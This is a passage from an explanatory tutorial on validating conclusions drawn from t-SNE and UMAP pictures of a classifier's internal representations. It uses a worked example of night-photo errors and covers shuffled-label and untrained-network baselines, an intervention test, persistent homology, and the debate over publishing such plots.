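The engineer now returns to the 512-dimensional vectors, which the projection can't have distorted. The measure has to match the claim, as Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, a survey of 133 papers on making projections more reliable. For example, a score for how well a picture preserves distances is weak evidence about its clusters.

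She first checks what share of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours the picture keeps. The average is 30%, compared with 0.5% by chance, but it is only 22% in the corner, so that part of the picture is less reliable. Her claim could still be true, since the new neighbours may be very similar to the lost ones.

To test whether errors lie close together, she computes

$$E=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{\text{errors among the 10 nearest neighbours of } i}{10}$$

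in the original space. The result is 24%. If errors were scattered at random, it would be about 10%, the error rate for the whole set.

She measures the separation between night and day in two ways. The first is the silhouette score, which compares a photograph's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A typical night photograph is at distance 18 from other night photographs and 20 from day photographs, so its score is $(20-18)/20=0.10$. In the t-SNE picture, the score is 0.62. The second is the distance between the centroids of the two groups, which is 8, or 0.4 times the typical distance between a night and a day photograph. The groups differ, but the white space around the corner of the picture makes the difference look much larger than it is.

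De Bodt and colleagues advise against the easier method of running a clustering algorithm on the picture's coordinates and studying the groups it finds, because the algorithm also picks up the picture's distortions. At perplexity 10, it would have reported two kinds of night photograph. PlaneSpot found many planted faults partly in this way, so such groups can be useful candidates, but the evidence for them has to come from somewhere else. De Bodt and colleagues mention promising results from clustering in five to ten dimensions, and think this approach needs more study.

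### Comparing with shuffled labels and untrained networks

Quality measures are hard to interpret on their own because the best possible score for a data set is usually unknown. So the engineer needs to know what scores she would get if her claims were false.

To find out, she shuffles the labels "right" and "wrong" among the photographs and computes $E$ again, 999 times. She shuffles only within each species. Foxes have a higher error rate and photographs of foxes resemble one another, so errors would lie fairly close together even if night made no difference. Shuffling within species preserves this effect and raises the average from 10% to 12%. The highest of the 999 values is 15%, well below the real 24%, so the $p$-value is

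$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } E\geq 24\%}{1+999}=\frac{1}{1000}$$

*Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) takes the same precaution when comparing two groups with data from several sites, shuffling the group labels within each site. It also tries several versions of the test and warns that the resulting $p$-values aren't confirmatory, because the researchers hadn't registered their choices in advance. The engineer's $p$-value has a similar weakness, since she got her idea from the same photographs she used to test it.

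Shuffling shows whether a pattern is stronger than chance, but not whether the network learned it. To test that, she runs the photographs through ten untrained networks of the same design, with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead salmon, argues for tests of this kind. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, it argues, so researchers should test a finding against explicit alternatives.

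The table compares the results. For the first row, the engineer keeps the trained network's errors as labels throughout, and for the other two she shuffles the "night" and "day" labels.

| Measure in the original space | Trained network | Shuffled labels, average | Untrained networks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the ten nearest neighbours of an error | 24% | 12% | 17% |
| Night photographs among the ten nearest neighbours of a night photograph | 70% | 10% | 55% |
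| Distance between night and day centroids, relative to the typical distance between a night and a day photograph | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The untrained networks already group the night photographs, because these are dark and grey and even random weights preserve such a large difference. Someone who compared the trained network only with shuffled labels might have concluded that it had learned to treat night as a category, but most of the grouping can be explained without learning. The engineer's three claims still hold because they don't include the claim that the network learned the difference.

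### Fresh photographs and an intervention

The engineer found the pattern in these 2,000 photographs, so she can't use them to test it independently. She collects 1,000 more from cameras in other places. The network gets 38 of the 100 night photographs wrong, and 63 of the 900 day photographs, or 7%. The difference is 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 41. The night error rate is lower than the original 45%, as often happens when people pick a group for its high error rate. If she had been unable to collect more photographs, she could have reserved half of the original 2,000 for the test before plotting anything.

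The third claim is about cause, so she has to change the representation and see whether the errors change. Night photographs may also be blurrier, and the blur could cause the errors. She takes the vector from the night centroid to the day centroid, calculated from the first set, adds it to the middle-layer representation of each new night photograph, and runs the later layers as usual. Before looking at the results, she predicts that this will reduce the number of errors by at least ten, and that adding a vector of the same length in a random direction will hardly change it.

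The number of errors falls from 38 to 21. With 20 random directions, it stays between 36 and 40. When she moves the day photographs the opposite way, towards night, their errors rise from 63 to 171. The network therefore responds to this difference, and correcting it removes 17 of the roughly 31 extra errors per 100 night photographs. The remaining extra errors may come from details that dark photographs don't show, which no shift can restore. A practical next step would be to retrain the network with more night photographs and test it on another fresh set.

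### Checking for a loop

To test whether points form a ring, de Bodt and colleagues recommend *persistent homology*, a method from topology that works on distances in the original space. Neighbour counts and silhouette scores can't show this. The method connects every two points at most $\varepsilon$ apart and fills in every triangle whose corners are all connected. As $\varepsilon$ grows, a loop appears when the points link up into a ring, and disappears when the triangles cover the hole. A loop that lasts over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ is more likely to be real than one that disappears almost at once.

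If 12 months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at $\varepsilon=0.52$. It lasts until three months spaced a third of the circle apart are all connected, at $\varepsilon=1.73$, more than three times the distance at which it appeared. The false ring that t-SNE drew around a tight group of points in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* should fail this test, because the original data has no hole in the middle.

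The test can also miss a real ring. If noise in many dimensions adds 100 to every squared distance, the loop of months appears at a distance of 10.01 and disappears at 10.15, so it barely lasts. Even a loop that lasts doesn't show whether a language model uses the positions between two weekdays.

The same method can track clusters by recording when separate groups of points join. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) use it to follow how classes form and merge from layer to layer, without first projecting the representations. They leave out loops because a loop describes a group's shape, not whether the group is separate from others.

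### Does the label "exploratory" protect readers?

Chari and Pachter doubt that researchers can separate exploration from confirmation. A picture may show a property of the data or of the method, and a user who can't tell which is exploring both at once. Since the method's settings can create or remove a pattern, people tend to stop adjusting them when the picture looks the way they expected, and the picture then confirms their bias. If researchers show such pictures at all, Chari and Pachter want them treated as cartoons that illustrate a finished analysis.

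De Bodt and colleagues acknowledge that a visual impression is hard to overcome even when it is misleading. For example, Kozlov (2024), in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, reports that geneticists feared readers would take a UMAP plot of genetic data from All of Us, a large American health study, as support for racist beliefs. According to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*, a later analysis of the same study's data found gradients that cut across racial and ethnic groups, not distinct clusters.

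One response is to leave the pictures out of papers. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warns that people who don't understand how it works can easily misread its plots. De Bodt and colleagues would still publish the plots, because few readers download the data behind a paper, and those who see a picture might notice something the researchers missed. They also point out that clustering algorithms involve subjective choices and can distort data even more, yet are criticized less.

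The critics are right that calling a plot exploratory is weak protection on its own, because the label doesn't change what readers see. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP plots, because tick marks suggest that distances are measurable, and reporting the settings tried. If a plot is central to the argument, they also recommend giving a quality measure, such as the share of neighbours kept. The engineer could also print the picture from an untrained network beside her own, so that readers can see that night photographs group together even without training.
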